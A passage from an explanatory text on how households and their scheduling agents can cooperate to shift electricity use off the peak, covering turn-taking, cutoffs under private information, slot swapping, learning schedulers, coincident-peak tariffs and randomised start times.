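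Longer reviews also help to detect one cheat in a large group. Among the 1,050 households, one that never takes its turn adds about 14 missed turns to a month's total, which typically varies by about 27 by chance. Over a year it adds about 173, against a typical variation of 95, so an unusually high count would be at least some evidence of cheating. This assumes that the households' exceptions are independent. If everybody needed heating at the same hour during a cold week, the missed turns would look like mass cheating.

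The utility company can avoid much of this difficulty. In Song and colleagues' design, smart meters report each household's use to the control centre, so the company can tell who missed a turn even if the neighbours can't. But it could then also charge that household directly, which would work much like an enforceable side payment, and the rotation would no longer depend on the neighbours' patience.

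### When moving is easier on some days

So far p has been the same every day. A real household's discomfort changes, and only the household knows by how much. Waiting until noon for the car may be no trouble on a Sunday but a serious nuisance before a long drive, and a strict rotation doesn't account for the difference.

Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, study two players who each receive a private number from 1 to 5 every round and choose to enter or stay out. A player who enters alone earns their number. If both enter, each earns a third of their own number. Staying out earns nothing. Entering is the dominant strategy, like running an appliance at the preferred time. The players can cooperate by taking turns or by each entering only when their number is above a cutoff.

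If both players always enter, they earn an average of 2 points a round between them. Entering only on a 3, 4 or 5 earns them 2.88, and taking turns earns them 3. If they could see both numbers and let the player with the higher one enter, they would earn 3.8, so private information lowers their joint earnings by at least 0.8 points a round.

Pairs of students played 80 rounds, learning their partner's number after each round in one version and never learning it in the other. In two other experiments, Kaplan and Ruffle added 100 to every number, so the values hardly differed from round to round. Taking turns then earned a pair 103 a round, compared with 77 for the best cutoff.

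| Values | Partner's number | Best described by a cutoff | Best described by taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Shown afterwards | 83% | 3% |
| 1 to 5 | Never shown | 72% | 8% |
| 101 to 105 | Shown afterwards | 3% | 73% |
| 101 to 105 | Never shown | 6% | 64% |

Most of the remaining players always entered. Kaplan and Ruffle conclude that people take turns at tasks that feel much the same each time and use cutoffs when the value varies a lot. A cutoff also avoids the first-mover problem, because a player can adopt one alone and loses little by giving way only in the least valuable rounds. Running a dishwasher is probably a routine task, while the value of charging a car before an uncertain day probably varies a lot.

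Cutoffs work less well in the household game because when both households have an easy day, both move and collide at noon. Suppose moving costs a household $275 in discomfort on easy days, which are one day in five, and more on other days. Easy days are independent between the households, and the other prices are those of the worked example. The table compares the joint daily cost of three arrangements.

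| Discomfort on the other days | Take turns | Move only on easy days | Share the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $325 | $815 | $950 | $1,000 |
| $625 | $1,055 | $950 | $1,000 |

When the hard days are only slightly harder, taking turns is much better and needs δ of only about 0.30. When they are very hard, a strict rotation costs more than sharing the peak, and moving on easy days saves just $50. Easy days also have to be fairly rare. If they came every other day, the households would collide so often that moving on easy days would cost more than never moving.

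The cutoff also has to be enforceable. In the table's example, that requires δ of at least 0.83 and a way for each agent to check afterwards whether the other household really had a hard day. Otherwise an agent could claim that any day was hard. Kaplan and Ruffle prove that a fixed cutoff isn't an equilibrium when the players never learn each other's private values. In their game, taking turns requires δ of at least 0.679, and the best cutoff requires 0.732 if the values are revealed afterwards. If they are never revealed, cooperation based on private values has to depend on the history of play. In their example, each player stays out exactly once in every two rounds and chooses which one, and this arrangement requires δ above 0.968.

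A quota like this seems the most practical compromise for households. Each would have to move on, say, six days a month and could pick the days, and the neighbours would only need to count the moves. But a quota doesn't prevent collisions or days when nobody moves.

### Swapping turns

Households could instead keep the rotation and exchange turns. *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange* (Khalid and Pournaras, 2025) proposes such a mechanism for appliance schedules. The agents first agree on a schedule that balances supply and demand, then swap time slots to get closer to their owners' preferred times. If two appliances that draw the same power for the same length of time trade places, total demand in every hour stays the same. On real household data, the swaps made consumers more comfortable and shared the discomfort more fairly without reducing the system's efficiency, even when the agents weren't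 altruistic.

A voluntary swap has to help both sides. If two owners both prefer two in the morning, the one who has that slot won't trade it for noon. Swaps within a single day therefore don't solve the two-household dilemma, and the agents still need a reason to accept the first schedule. Swapping turns across days is more promising. A household with an early flight on Monday, when its turn is due, can trade with one that is due on Thursday but has guests that evening. Both gain, neither has to reveal its discomfort, and each still takes the same number of turns.

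Turn-taking works only if the days when households can't shift their load differ. Song and colleagues simulated three households, with one shifting its load each day, and made some of them unavailable on certain weekdays. The average cost rose as more of them were unavailable on the same day, and it was highest when none of the three could shift on Mondays.

### Schemes that need no threats

Agents can also plan ahead without rewarding or punishing each other. *An Online Learning Algorithm for Demand Response in Smart Grid* (Bahrami, Wong and Huang, 2017) models households whose prices and appliance use change unpredictably. Each household observes only its own situation and some information from the utility, and its scheduler learns from the results of past decisions. In simulation, the households' expected cost fell by 28% and the ratio of peak to average demand fell by 13%, compared with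 no scheduling. Households that planned for the long term paid 17% less than short-term planners.

These schedulers reach a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's choice depends only on the current situation and not on who did what before. The agents therefore can't punish each other, even by mistake, or repay favours. In the two-household game, where every day is the same, such an agent would stay at the peak every day if p is above 0. The 17% comes from better planning, such as running an appliance before a likely price rise.

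Some tariffs give households a stronger reason to shift their load even if they never interact again. Under a coincident-peak charge, customers pay according to their use in the hour when the whole system's demand is highest, which they learn only afterwards. Texas bases such a charge on one hour in each of four summer months, and it can make up 30% of an organisation's monthly electricity costs. *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving* (Chen, Sethuraman and Xu, 2025) models this as a game with two customers and two periods, then extends it to more customers.

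They find that self-interested customers cut the peak as much as a central planner would. The total cost is also the same when customers have little flexibility. With more flexibility it is higher than under the planner, and the gap grows with customers' flexibility and with the differences in what shifting costs them. Since the peak is the same in both cases, the extra cost must arise because customers who find shifting expensive do too much of it.

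Chen and colleagues' model works without repetition partly because customers can shift any amount and the cost rises with the square of that amount, so a small shift costs almost nothing. A household with one indivisible appliance can't make small shifts. The model also lets each customer observe the other's demand, which a home on a shared line could do only roughly. Chen and colleagues recommend putting flexible customers into large systems, because small systems are more sensitive to their members' flexibility.

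The simplest remedy is for each device to start at a random time within the allowed window. Suppose 100 cars each need two hours at 5 kilowatts. If they all start at midnight, they draw 500 kilowatts. If each starts at a random time between midnight and six, about a third are charging at any moment between two and six, drawing about 170 kilowatts on average and rarely more than 240. This requires no information about other cars and no reciprocity between households.

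Owners will accept a random start if they don't mind the delay, for example when a car only has to be charged by eight. Otherwise, each would rather turn off the randomness and start at their preferred time, so the device must come with the setting locked or the owner must get something in return. Random starts also need many appliances to work well. For two households with one appliance each, even the best random rule achieves only a fifth of the possible saving.
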